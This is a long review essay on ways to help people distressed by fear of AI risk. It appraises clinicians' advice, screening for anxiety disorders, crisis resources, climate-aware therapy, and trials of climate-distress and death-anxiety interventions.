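Several clinicians have written advice for people who are anxious about AI. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes a patient who said this but wasn't having panic attacks or showing signs of an anxiety disorder. He recommends naming the worry, reading fewer alarming headlines, learning how AI works in your own field, and asking who is responsible when it goes wrong. Thriveworks, an American therapy company, suggests writing feelings down, challenging catastrophic thoughts, listing what you can control, and spending time with other people. In GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety*, the psychologist Walter Matweychuk advises readers to dispute their fears and practise with AI tools for 15 minutes a day. The Conversation published similar tips when the European Union's AI law was still a draft.

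None of this advice cites a trial on fear of AI, so the table shows how well each item seems to suit each fear, not how well it works.

| Advice | Who gives it | Fear of losing a job or being misled | Fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the specific worry | Blashki, Thriveworks | Often suggests a next step | Makes the fear clearer, but may not suggest a next step |
| Cut down on headlines or screens | Blashki, Thriveworks, The Conversation | Suitable, if the person still hears about changes at work | Suitable, since few headlines change what anyone should do |
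| Learn about AI or use it more | Blashki, GoodTherapy, The Conversation, Futurism | Directly useful | Makes AI more familiar but no safer |
| Challenge catastrophic thoughts | Thriveworks, GoodTherapy | Suitable, because "I'll never work again" is usually too certain | Can correct false certainty, but can't remove the risk |
| Follow regulation or ask for safeguards | Blashki, The Conversation | Can establish who must put an error right | Relevant, but one person has little influence |
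| List what you can control | Thriveworks | Usually produces several actions | Produces fewer actions, though they include how to spend this evening |

The difference is clearest in advice about learning to use AI. Ryan warns people against avoiding AI and suggests approaching it gradually, as a therapist might suggest to someone afraid of dogs. This works for dogs because the person spends time with one without being bitten. An office worker who dreads AI may likewise find that it is a manageable tool. But someone who fears what AI will be able to do in three years learns little about that from using today's model, and may be more frightened if it is impressive.

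Blashki observes that anxiety usually eases once concerns become specific and actionable. "AI may kill my daughter" is already specific but hardly actionable. He wrote in February that fears of an AI apocalypse weren't everyday concerns for most people and surfaced during high-profile stories. That may still be true, but there have been many more such stories since. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), which republished the Thriveworks advice two weeks after Coxon's warning, covers data centres, deepfakes and children's schooling, but not extinction.

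Matweychuk writes that most catastrophic fears about AI are "exaggerated and unprovable". Many are exaggerated, but being unprovable doesn't count against a fear. Homeowners have good reason to buy insurance even though they can't prove their house will burn down next year. Someone who has read Hinton's views on AI risk would probably stop listening to a therapist who made Matweychuk's claim.

The distinction Matweychuk draws between a strong wish and a demand is more useful. It comes from rational emotive behaviour therapy, the early relative of CBT that he practises. "AI must not kill us" is a demand that nobody can enforce. A mother could replace it with "I desperately want AI not to kill us, and nobody can promise me it won't", which she can believe whatever her p(doom). He also suggests replacing "awful" with "quite bad", which is sensible advice about losing a job but would be insulting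 to her if applied to the death of her children.

Thriveworks asks readers to check their thoughts for absolute words, predictions stated as facts, and the assumption that only one outcome is possible. These checks would turn "AI will kill us by 2030" into "AI might kill us, and I don't know when", which is more accurate for nearly everyone. It also suggests the replacement thought "I'm catastrophizing about something I can't control right now". This fits someone who has exaggerated the danger, but not someone who puts the risk at 10% after careful thought.

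Researchers have tested writing about feelings, though not for fear of AI. In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli combined 146 randomised studies and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations across many kinds of outcome. This is very small, but writing costs almost nothing. It can also turn into rumination, so it makes sense to stop after about twenty minutes and to give up the practice if it leaves the person feeling worse.

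### What a general service can do

An ordinary clinician can find out whether someone has a treatable condition without having a view on superintelligence. If a patient tells his GP, "AI is going to kill us all, and I can't sleep," what she does next should depend on what else he tells her.

| What else the GP learns | What it may be | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| For at least six months he has worried on most days, about money and his health as well as AI, and can't stop | Generalised anxiety disorder | CBT, an antidepressant or both |
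| For at least two weeks he has been low nearly every day, lost interest in things and felt worthless | Depression | Talking therapy, an antidepressant or both |
| He rereads the same forecasts for two hours a day because he can't bear the doubt, and hates doing it | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Exposure and response prevention, sometimes with an antidepressant |
| He is certain that the AI in his phone is putting thoughts into his head | Psychosis | Urgent specialist assessment, usually followed by antipsychotic medication and practical support |

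These conditions can overlap, and the GP can't tell from any of them whether AI is dangerous. She should also ask about alcohol, caffeine, drugs and medication, and may test for an overactive thyroid, which can cause a racing heart and poor sleep. She should ask what else has happened too, because if Neil's wife left him in August, for example, he may find AI easier to talk about.

Many services begin with a questionnaire. People completing the GAD-7, which Robert Spitzer and colleagues published in 2006, rate how often seven problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, scoring each from 0 to 3. One of the items is "Feeling afraid, as if something awful might happen". Neil could honestly score 3 on that because of his beliefs about AI, but he would need seven more points from other problems, such as restlessness or trouble relaxing, to reach 10, a common threshold for further assessment.

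A score of 10 or more isn't a diagnosis. In Spitzer's study, 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder scored at least 10, but so did 18% of people without it. If ten people in a group of 100 have the disorder, about nine of them would score at least 10, and so would about 16 of the other 90. A clinician therefore has to talk to Neil before deciding what his score means.

Distress about AI risk is an awkward fit for the standard definition of generalised anxiety disorder, which in the American diagnostic manual requires excessive worry about several things for at least six months. Someone who worries only about AI might not qualify, and someone whose fear began with Coxon's post couldn't meet the six-month requirement until March 2027. A clinician might instead diagnose an adjustment disorder, a troubling reaction that begins within three months of a stressful event or change. To judge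 whether the worry is excessive, the clinician can ask for a record like Marta's, showing how many hours the worry takes up and what decisions it leads to.

Some people distressed by AI risk will have no disorder. *Existential Distress Is Real and Increasingly Common* (2026), a column reposted on QOSHE, argues that existential distress is a clinical concern in its own right, not just a form of anxiety or depression. Clinicians can take that suffering seriously without calling it an illness. A few conversations or a peer group may be enough for someone who is sad about the future but still sleeps, works and sees friends.

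Neil could start by telling his GP how the fear affects him ("I'm sleeping four hours a night and I've missed three shifts"), so that they don't spend a ten-minute appointment on whether AI is dangerous. He should then say what he is afraid of, because she needs to know this to tell an obsession from a delusion. If she calls the fear silly, he can still ask her to treat the sleeplessness.

People distressed by AI risk may find it harder to get an appointment than to explain their fear to a therapist. In BACP's survey, 36% of therapists had more demand than they could meet, so they kept a waiting list or sent people elsewhere. In England, adults can refer themselves to the free NHS Talking Therapies service without seeing a GP.

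### When help is urgent

A person needs help the same day if they are thinking about killing themselves, especially if they have a plan or have begun to prepare. So does a parent who starts to think their children would be better off dead than living through what they think is coming. People also need urgent care if they have stopped eating or drinking, can't look after themselves or someone who depends on them, or have barely slept for several nights yet feel full of energy.

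Losing contact with reality is an emergency too, for example if someone says that an AI model has ordered them to destroy a building. A friend who hears something like that should stay calm, keep the person company if it is safe, and call for help. They don't need to argue about what the person said.

In the United States, people in crisis can call or text the 988 lifeline or use its online chat. In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answers calls on 116 123 at any hour. People in England can also call 111 and choose the mental-health option. Blashki refers Australians to Beyond Blue on 1300 22 46 36. If anyone's life is in immediate danger, the emergency number is 911 in the United States, 999 in the UK, 000 in Australia and 112 anywhere in the European Union.

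The person who answers doesn't need to know anything about AI. "I'm thinking about killing myself and I don't feel safe tonight" is enough to start the conversation.

A chatbot is a poor substitute for these services. In the American Psychiatric Association's poll, 35% of adults said that if they were struggling, they would be willing to talk to a chatbot instead of a professional. In the survey of British practitioners that Newton reports, 88% were concerned that such tools lack clinical oversight. Someone who suspects that an AI system is sending them private messages has a further reason to talk to a person.

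### How climate-aware therapists work

Climate-aware therapists, who belong to several networks, have spent years helping people who fear for the world and not only for themselves. In the UK, the Climate Psychology Alliance offers adults with "eco-related distress" up to three free sessions with a qualified professional (*Free sessions with a climate-aware therapist*). The Alliance's *Find the support you're looking for* also describes "climate cafés", where people talk and listen without giving advice or trying to fix the problem. Members' fees help pay for training and for peer supervision, in which therapists discuss their work with one another. In Germany, Psychologists for Future offers free counselling in German and English.

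The Climate Psychiatry Alliance and its sister organisation, the Climate Psychology Alliance North America, share a directory of climate-aware therapists. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that it listed more than 400 therapists in the United States, compared with 80 therapists and coaches on the effective altruism community's list. The Climate Psychiatry Alliance's *Register as a Climate-Aware Therapist* requires therapists to state that they hold a licence in good standing and pledge that their services will follow the scientific consensus on climate change. The Climate Psychology Alliance North America's *Become a Climate-Aware Therapist* says the organisers don't verify licences, so clients should check with the licensing board. Coaches on the effective altruism list describe their own qualifications.

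Being listed as a climate-aware therapist doesn't guarantee specialist training. Courses exist, such as a climate psychology certificate from the California Institute of Integral Studies, but the psychologist Susan Clayton said in Scientific American's *Therapists Are Reckoning with Eco-anxiety* that hardly any therapists had been trained specifically for climate anxiety. *When Climate Anxiety Enters the Therapy Room* found that clinicians report lower confidence, less willingness to help and greater distress when a client has climate anxiety. Ordinary therapists may well react in the same way to a client who fears AI.

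It is unclear whether the networks take on people whose fear is only about AI. The British alliance offers its free sessions for eco-related distress, but individual therapists may interpret their work more broadly. Jenni Silverstein, co-director of the North American alliance, told Nonprofit Quarterly of a growing need to address "climate and other existential threats". Someone frightened of AI, not climate change, could ask a therapist before booking whether they work with that fear.

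### How much of the approach suits AI

In TIME, Haupt (2024) collected advice from climate-aware therapists. Leslie Davenport, who teaches climate psychology, told her the first step is "full validation", meaning people should understand that their worry, anger or guilt isn't irrational. The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren recommended putting the energy of those emotions into action, such as cycling instead of driving, or campaigning. AI differs from climate change in ways that affect both suggestions.

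Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are heating the planet, so a therapist can pledge to respect that consensus. AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ widely, so a therapist who told clients that the threat was certain, or dismissed it, would be taking a side.

A therapist can validate a feeling without endorsing a forecast. "Anyone who believed that would be frightened" is true whether or not AI is dangerous. Climate-aware therapists should already have some practice at this, because some fears about global warming go beyond the scientific consensus. If a client is sure that climate change will wipe out humanity by 2040, the therapist can treat warming as real without agreeing with that prediction.

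Climate change and AI risk also differ in timing. Marion Belanger, a climate-aware therapist in Connecticut, said of climate change, "It's here and people are living with it." Her clients may be grieving for a flooded home or a summer too hot to spend outdoors. Someone who fears extinction from AI usually has no such loss to mourn, and the catastrophe may come suddenly or never. Practices for living with uncertainty therefore suit people distressed by AI risk better than practices for mourning losses.

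People worried about climate change also have more they can do on an ordinary day, such as cycling to work, than people worried about AI. Someone who fears AI could stop using chatbots, but that would barely affect the companies building them, and using one to write a shopping list doesn't make that person responsible for the danger. Most of what they could usefully do is political or occasional, such as writing to their representative. This may also affect their mood, since the climate studies linked individual action to less distress and collective action to more. Advice to "take action" could therefore leave them mostly with the kind linked to more distress.

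Some climate-aware therapists think therapy should do more than relieve symptoms. In Inside Climate News' *In the Developing Field of Climate Psychology, ‘Eco-Anxiety’ Is a Rational Response*, a therapist named Couchman argues for helping people to act, because the world that causes their symptoms needs changing. He also admits that sleeplessness, nausea and an inability to think about anything else can be overwhelming, and that people sometimes need a way to shut out the noise. The case for relieving symptoms first is stronger with AI. An exhausted client is less able to judge a disputed risk, and a therapist who steers her into a campaign may be acting on his own opinion of AI rather than hers.

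Listening circles and peer supervision need the least adaptation, because neither depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Supervision may be especially valuable because therapists see the same news as their clients, and some also wonder whether AI will replace them. The Climate Psychiatry Alliance's guidance not to presume "the presence or absence of climate-related distress" is also worth adopting. A client who mentions AI may be terrified of it or may only be explaining why work was busy, so the therapist has to ask.

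## Trials of help for climate distress and other global fears

Nobody appears to have tested whether any kind of help relieves AI risk distress. A December 2026 search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, found no trials or before-and-after studies. That single search left out preprints and forums, so it may have missed a small pilot. The closest match is the CBT Lab, a course that AI safety researchers have taken, but it isn't specifically for people who fear AI, and its studies had no untreated group.

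Some researchers have measured the fear without trying to treat it. For example, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, used an online questionnaire to assess how common such anxiety was in Saudi Arabia. In the nearest thing to an AI-specific trial, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen compared surgical patients who had a structured conversation about AI before their operation with patients who had a supportive conversation of the same length. The first group were less anxious just before surgery and felt more in control. This result may not apply to fear of superintelligence, because nobody can tell people what a superintelligence will do in the way a surgeon can explain what software will do during an operation. The trial's design is more useful than its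 result, because it gave both groups equal attention, which hardly any studies of climate distress have done.

### Many suggestions and few tests

The literature on climate distress is larger, though for years it was mostly advice. In *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety*, Baudon and Jachens (2021) found 999 records and kept 34, which dated from 2005 to 2019. Twenty were conceptual or reflective papers, and the rest included magazine articles and a blog post. Only four reported empirical research. Two of those evaluated an intervention, and the review listed no controlled trials.

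One of the two evaluations followed a group that discussed dreams related to climate change. Its members said this helped them work through difficult emotions and engage with the problem. The other looked at Carbon Conversations, groups in which people talk about climate change and try to cut their own emissions. Half of the participants agreed that the groups had helped them face their worries, and some made radical cuts. Neither result shows that participants became less depressed or anxious.

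Baudon and Jachens still recommended group work that makes room for grief, mainly because many writers favoured it. Of the 34 records, 21 suggested joining supportive groups and 15 suggested taking action. These are counts of opinions, and therapists who read one another's papers aren't independent sources.

Later reviews found more programmes but not much more testing. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* (2024) identified 37 programmes, most without a formal evaluation. Of the 24 from outside academic journals, three reported some positive results of their own, but none described a formal evaluation method. For *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (May 2026), Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues searched for creative, educational, action-based and nature-based programmes and found only 11 results.

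A much larger review, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, pooled 28 earlier reviews covering 344 studies. It included only interventions tested against a control group, but it also covered nature-based treatments for mental health in general, so most of the studies may have nothing to do with fear about the climate. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderately credible for only 10 of the 91 effects they examined, and one of the institutions behind the review announced it under the headline *A study demonstrates a lack of solid data*.

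People can also mistake research on treating disaster survivors for research on treating fear of the future. The British government's *Mental health support for climate change* reports strong evidence that CBT reduces post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and insomnia after floods and wildfires. A therapist can help a woman whose house flooded last winter to recognise that the flood is over, but someone who fears what climate change or AI will do in the next thirty years can't learn that the danger has passed.

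### Two Swedish trials

The most relevant trial tested ClimateCope, an eight-week online CBT course. Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 adults, aged 23 to 73, to start at once or join a waiting list. According to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, participants had to have mental health problems caused or worsened by the climate crisis. The researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric conditions.

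Every participant began with an introduction and ended with a plan for maintaining their progress. For the six weeks in between, the researchers chose from 13 other modules to suit each person's symptoms and wishes. Each module contained explanations, exercises and worksheets. Psychology students, supervised by clinicians, sent feedback by text every week and answered questions within a day. The modules presented distress as understandable, taught ways of coping and encouraged people to act on their values. Nothing in them cast doubt on the reality or seriousness of climate change.

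*Sustainable Choices* (Lenhard, Fernández de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger trial of a course with a different aim, teaching people climate-friendly habits over five weeks online. The trial also tested whether the course improved their well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 694 Swedish adults to the course or a waiting list. The table shows effect sizes at the end of each course, and a dash marks an outcome that only the other trial reported.

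| Outcome | ClimateCope (60 people) | Sustainable Choices (694 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or low mood | Improved (0.87) | No clear difference |
| Stress | Improved (0.76) | – |
| General anxiety | No clear difference | – |
| Distress or worry about the climate | Improved (0.79) | No clear difference |
| Quality of life or well-being | Improved (0.79) | No clear difference |
| Meaning and purpose | – | Improved (0.23) |
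| Climate-friendly behaviour | No clear difference | Increased (0.34) |

ClimateCope reduced general symptoms and distress about climate change. A standardized effect of 0.79 would leave the average treated person less distressed about the climate than about 79% of people on the waiting list. With only 30 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3.

General anxiety didn't clearly improve, which is disappointing for anyone whose main problem is fear. The course may not reduce anxiety, or the trial may have been too small to tell. A trial of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting a reduction of half a standard deviation.

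The same problem affects the most encouraging claim about ClimateCope, that it relieved distress "without reducing pro-environmental behaviour". The trial could easily have missed a moderate drop in that behaviour, though it is some evidence that treatment doesn't make people give up altogether.

The comparison with a waiting list probably makes the course look better than it is, partly because people on the list received no weekly messages from a sympathetic person and may have put off looking for other support. Participants had mostly answered advertisements on social media, so they already wanted this kind of help. People who seek help only because someone else insists might gain less.

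### Does doing more reduce worry?

Sustainable Choices had almost the opposite results. People who took the course did more for the climate, especially in what they ate and bought, and felt their lives had somewhat more meaning. The course did not clearly reduce their worry or improve their mood.

This trial comes closest to a randomised test of the slogan that "action is the antidote to anxiety". Unlike the studies of activists, it randomly assigned who was encouraged to act. The result suggests that action can add to people's sense of meaning without removing their fear, which matches what the PauseAI volunteer in Phoenix reported.

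The trial is still an imperfect test. The course was mainly meant to change behaviour, so many participants may have had little worry to begin with. *Sustainable Choices* also measured worry and low mood with only two questions each, which could miss small changes. Changing one's diet is also very different from campaigning against AI companies. However, the researchers followed people for six months, longer than most studies in this area, and 84% of participants would recommend the course.

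A university course on climate change had a similar outcome. According to the Mind & Life Institute's *Combining Mindfulness Training with Climate Education*, early results suggest that students learned more and significantly reduced their carbon footprints, but their stress, resilience and well-being changed little. The team had also offered optional online mindfulness sessions, but only about 10% of students made time for them. An organisation that wants its staff to learn coping practices will probably have to set aside working hours for the training.

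### What people remembered a year later

A year after treatment, the ClimateCope team sent all 60 participants another questionnaire. By then the waiting-list group had also taken the course, so there was no untreated group left for comparison. Only 23 people replied, and nine of them agreed to an interview. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes what those nine said. All nine had been less distressed about the climate after treatment than before it, so the interviews did not include anyone the course hadn't helped. The interviewer had also helped to write the course and had worked as one of its therapists, which may have made it awkward for participants to criticise it.

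Most of them still worried. One woman said that "sober concern" had replaced her old "doomsday panic", and that she thought about the climate every day without letting it limit her life. Another concluded that "even if I feel worse, it doesn't mean the climate gets better". A third compared looking after herself to putting on her own oxygen mask before helping anyone else.

The course affected participants' behaviour in different ways. One woman had wanted to become an activist but felt stuck, and the course helped her start. Another replaced her heating system. Others carried on as before, and one woman turned down voluntary work to keep her commitments manageable. Researchers who only asked whether people did more would have counted her as a failure, though she may be able to keep going for longer.

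Participants also had complaints that would probably apply to a similar course about AI. New modules arrived faster than some people could use them. One woman found it hard to face "monsters" that she had carefully put away. Another needed someone to talk to, and text messages weren't enough. Russia invaded Ukraine during the course, and one participant began to feel that preventing a world war was more urgent than the climate. People in treatment for fear of AI could expect similar interruptions whenever a company announced a new model.

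### Studies still to report

The Swedish group had already tested internet CBT in a pilot trial for people distressed by Covid, reported in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aminoff, Sellén and colleagues, 2021). Both courses had to help people live with a global threat that none of them could remove alone. Research on the pandemic is a limited guide to distress about AI, though, because people could see infections fall and vaccines arrive.

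A German project called CliMACT may provide better evidence. *Feasibility and initials signals of efficacy* describes a randomised trial of 50 people aged 14 to 25 with climate distress. Half received only their usual care. The other half also had three sessions with a mental-health professional and used a phone app for six weeks, which prompted them to practise exercises from acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and compassion-focused therapy. Some prompts appeared when they reported feeling bad. The researchers finished collecting data in August 2025 and expected to publish in 2026.

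The same project has registered a larger trial. ISRCTN's *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion* lists distress about climate change as the main outcome, measured straight after the training and three months later. This trial should be especially useful for AI risk distress because ACT doesn't require people to decide how likely a catastrophe is. The control group will again receive only usual care, without equal attention from a professional.

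*Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* describes a planned study of a ten-week course that researchers launched in California in 2024. The study was designed to measure the course's effects on distress, mental health and students' confidence that they can make a difference. One of the course's professors told Julia Busiek of the university's newsroom that many students had gone from feeling powerless and alone to feeling connected and engaged. This is his impression of a course he helped create, and the study's results are needed to test it.

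### Climate cafés

Most people who want to talk with others about their fear will find a discussion group more easily than a trial. Climate cafés began in the UK in 2015, inspired by "death cafés", where people talk about dying, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Climate Cafés*. Some climate cafés are only for talking about feelings, while others encourage people to plan action together.

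At York University in Canada, people spend the first few minutes writing name tags and getting to know one another. Atmos' *How Climate Cafes Help Activists Cope With Anxiety and Burnout* describes cafés where the host usually starts by asking what feelings people associate with the climate crisis and how they are dealing with them. No feeling counts as good or bad. Later questions may concern food, fashion or something in the news, and the host might finish by asking what has brought people "a glimmer lately". AI Feelings Circle is similar, but its turns are more formal.

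Researchers have barely evaluated these cafés. According to York University, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2024 found no academic study that met its criteria. It found 41 other documents, such as organisations' own reports, in which people described feeling less isolated, less anxious and more hopeful. These accounts may be skewed towards good experiences, because organisations have little reason to publish comments from people who didn't come back.

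*What happens in Climate Cafés* reports interviews with only seven people, all women, who attended cafés run by the Climate Psychology Alliance. They valued having others listen to their concerns and take them seriously, and felt more connected. Researchers interviewed them again three months later. Goodnet's *How Cafes Are Creating Space to Talk About the Planet* summarises a Canadian study based on interviews with 17 people, ten of whom ran cafés. All 17 had some involvement in climate activism, so the study can't show how a café affects a newcomer who has never met an activist.

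In *Evaluating University Climate Wellness Models*, Bryan-Carbonell and Merghani (2025) asked students in circles based on climate cafés to rate their motivation, support and confidence in coping immediately before and after each event. They got 24 responses before and 26 after, so they can't have compared before and after ratings for every student. Same-day ratings also can't show whether anyone slept better that week.

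None of these studies can show whether cafés reduce anxiety or depression. They do make it plausible that an hour of honest conversation leaves people feeling less alone, which is reason enough for someone with mild distress to try a café.

### The Good Grief Network's ten steps

The Good Grief Network, an American non-profit, runs a ten-step programme that lasts longer than a climate café. Its co-founder LaUra Schmidt had found in her research that people who knew more about climate science tended to feel more loneliness, grief and despair, according to Inside Climate News' *Group Therapy Sessions Proliferate for People Afflicted With ‘Eco-Distress’*. She created the programme with Aimee Lewis Reau, and the network modelled it on twelve-step groups for relatives of alcoholics, who also have to live with a problem they can't fix.

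Good Grief Network's *10 Steps to Resilience & Empowerment in a Chaotic Climate* describes a programme in which a group of up to 15, including two facilitators, meets for two hours a week over ten weeks. Each meeting begins with introductions, a check-in and a short exercise to calm people and focus their attention. The group then turns to that week's step, and anyone who wants to can say what it brings up for them. Participants don't debate what others share. The facilitators have done 36 hours of training, but the programme isn't therapy.

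No outcome study of these groups seems to exist, so nobody knows whether they reduce symptoms, climate distress or people's willingness to act. The fixed length is sensible because it gives members a natural point to ask whether the group is helping them.

The first step, "Accept the severity of the predicament", would need rewriting for AI. A climate group can rely on measured warming, but in an AI group, a member with a p(doom) of 5% and another with a p(doom) of 90% disagree about the severity. Pressure to accept one view would cause the trouble that Undenial Club risks. The second step, which asks people to be with uncertainty, would suit both members without changes.

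### The Work That Reconnects

The Work That Reconnects began before climate distress was recognised as a problem. Joanna Macy, an activist and scholar of Buddhism, developed these workshops with colleagues in the 1970s, when concern about nuclear war was growing. Workshop leaders later extended them to climate change and other threats.

Chris Johnstone has run the workshops for more than 30 years and wrote a book about them with Macy. He explains that leaders first help participants see their "pain for the world" as a sign of love, like grief for a relative who has died. Participants then talk in pairs or groups by completing sentences such as "When I consider the condition of our world, I think things are getting…". In the last part, they explore what role they could play in a recovery. Some of the theory treats the Earth as a living whole that acts through people. A reader frightened of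 AI might find this unconvincing, but the sentence exercise doesn't depend on it.

Johnstone, in *Gaian psychology in practice*, also reports one of the few outcome studies of this work. A year after leading residential workshops in 1992 and 1993, he sent questionnaires to all 40 participants and received 31 replies. More than 90% said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference, and more than three-quarters had found it personally healing "quite a lot" or "very deeply". The study had no control group and no measurements from before the workshops. Johnstone asked about healing and empowerment but did not measure depression, fear or what participants had done since. Participants may also have rated the workshops generously because they liked him.

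Johnstone asked whether the workshop had harmed anyone, which few evaluators of such groups seem to do. Six of the 31 respondents reported some harm, and three of them called it moderate or worse. One woman rated the workshop both "very deeply" harmful and "very deeply" healing. It had stirred up old grief, and she left before the closing exercises and later went into therapy. Another participant felt rejected by the group. Johnstone takes the results as reassuring because nobody mentioned feeling depressed or traumatised by their feelings about the world. But nine people never replied, so the share of participants harmed could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the nine were harmed, to 38%, if all were. Anyone who runs a similar workshop about AI would be wise to telephone people who leave early.

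Research has moved slowly since then. *Explorando los efectos de El Trabajo que Reconecta de Joanna Macy* (2023) found no earlier studies of the practice, though Johnstone had published his study two decades before. Its author was inspired to do the research by enthusiasm after a retreat. In April 2026, the host of Mind & Life Institute's *Systems Change The Work That Reconnects* (2026) said that academic research on the workshops was only just beginning.

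Johnstone's participants attended after the Cold War, so even his study doesn't show how much the workshops helped people who feared nuclear war. Such evidence would have been a closer guide to AI risk distress than most research on climate distress, because a nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, could happen suddenly or not at all.

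## Trials of therapy for fear of death and uncertainty

A person frightened of AI may fear dying, be unable to reason the threat away, and have to wait years to learn whether it was real. Trials have tested therapy for each of these problems in other groups, mostly people with advanced cancer, cancer survivors who fear recurrence, and people with generalised anxiety disorder.

These results apply to AI risk distress only if the fears are similar enough to respond to the same methods. The therapy must also work without persuading people that the danger is small, because a therapist can't honestly promise that about AI, and without advantages that cancer patients usually have, such as a firm diagnosis and relatives who believe them. Trials in advanced cancer suggest that therapy can work without such persuasion, since the therapists weren't trying to convince patients that they would live.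 Trials in generalised anxiety are weaker evidence of this, because most everyday worries never come true.

### Treating the fear of death itself

In Psychology Tools' *Insights*, the psychologist Rachel Menzies says that therapists treating obsessive-compulsive disorder usually try to correct a client's estimate of a particular danger, such as a house fire. They rarely address the underlying fear of death, and she thinks clients might do better in the long run if they did. Her suggestion suits distress about AI risk well, because a therapist can work on the fear of death without knowing how likely extinction is.

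Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety*, combined 15 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.45. That would leave the average treated person less afraid of death than about 67% of the comparison group. The effect size was 1.7 for CBT and 0.20 for the other therapies combined, though the latter result could have been chance. According to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, the most effective CBT treatments centred on graded exposure, in which people approach what they fear in steps. Someone might read obituaries, then write a will, then visit a cemetery, continuing with each step until the fear eases.

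An effect of 1.7 is hard to believe for any talking therapy, because it would leave the average treated person less afraid than about 96% of the comparison group. The estimate comes from only five trials, and Menzies and colleagues rated the quality of the research as mostly low. According to NEJM Journal Watch, ten of the 15 trials studied non-clinical groups, who may have little in common with someone who expects AI to kill their family.

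*Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a newer analysis, ranks the therapies differently. It compared ten therapies across 15 trials with 926 patients. Twelve of the trials took place in Iran. On a 15-point scale, patients scored 3.1 points lower with ACT than with usual care, and 1.9 points lower with CBT. The difference between ACT and CBT could be due to chance. The top-ranked therapy reportedly lowered scores by 45 points, three times the length of the scale. That figure came from one trial of 32 people that used a different questionnaire, so the ranking is not a sound reason to choose a therapy.

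*Evaluating the effectiveness of selected existential therapies for death anxiety* (Harahap, Renidayati and colleagues, 2026) is also inconclusive. It pooled nine trials with 821 cancer patients and found an effect of 0.20, but calls this effect statistically significant in one place and not in another. It also seems to have combined questionnaires that score in opposite directions.

Better evidence on CBT may come from *Online Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Death Anxiety*, a trial in which the University of Sydney plans to enrol 256 adults with anxiety-related disorders. Half will take an online course and half will join a waiting list. In the pilot, only 10 of 20 people finished the course, and 6 of those 10 became reliably less afraid of death.

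Researchers have also studied psychedelic drugs. *Confronting mortality* reports an average effect of 0.70 on death anxiety, but that average comes from eight studies with very inconsistent results, and only four of them involved patients. This evidence does not justify a frightened person trying these drugs alone.

### Therapy for people with advanced cancer

William Breitbart and colleagues in New York drew on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's idea that people can find meaning even in suffering when they developed meaning-centred group psychotherapy. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* describes its eight weekly sessions on subjects such as identity, sources of meaning and the legacy a person will leave.

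In a 2015 trial, Breitbart's team assigned 253 patients with advanced cancer to meaning-centred groups or to ordinary support groups of the same length. Patients in the meaning-centred groups improved more in depression, hopelessness and quality of life, even when the analysis included the 81 people who never attended a session. Anxiety didn't clearly differ between the two.

The comparison was unusually demanding because the support groups received as much time and sympathy as the meaning-centred groups. But the meaning-centred groups started out more depressed. Among people who attended at least once, their average depression score fell from 16.4 to 11.4, while the average in the support groups fell from 12.8 to 10.5. The meaning-centred groups improved more but still had the higher average at the end. Unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average anyway, which may explain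 some of the difference in improvement.

Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, tested a more individual therapy in Toronto. CALM usually consists of three to six sessions about symptoms and dealing with doctors, changes in relationships, meaning, and mortality. The researchers randomly assigned 305 cancer patients, most of whom could expect to live another 12 to 18 months, to CALM plus usual care or usual care alone. CALM reduced depression by 0.23 standard deviations after three months and by 0.29, or 1.3 points on a 27-point scale, after six.

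CALM didn't clearly reduce fear of death overall. Among patients who began with moderate fear, those who received CALM were less afraid at six months than those in usual care, by 0.68 standard deviations, but CALM had no clear effect on patients who began with the least or most fear. This is discouraging for people terrified of AI, who would presumably resemble the most frightened group, though each group was so small that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

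German researchers then compared CALM with ordinary supportive counselling in 206 patients who were distressed or depressed at the start. Both groups improved, and CALM was no better. In *Reduction of death anxiety in patients with advanced cancer in short-term psychotherapy*, Oberth, Springer and colleagues (2025) combined the two groups and found that fear of death had fallen by 0.43 standard deviations after three months and 0.50 after six. The trial had no untreated group, so they couldn't tell whether therapy or time was responsible. A later analysis found no difference in what the sessions covered, so the experienced counsellors may have been doing much the same as the CALM therapists.

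Most of the other CALM trials come from China, and their results look far more favourable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully Therapy on Health‐Related Outcomes*, combined 11 trials with 1,284 patients and found an effect of 1.06 on anxiety and 0.65 on depression. But the effect on anxiety was 1.64 in the trials that used one questionnaire and 0.14 in the two that used another, and the smaller effect could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low. I would give more weight to the modest Canadian result.

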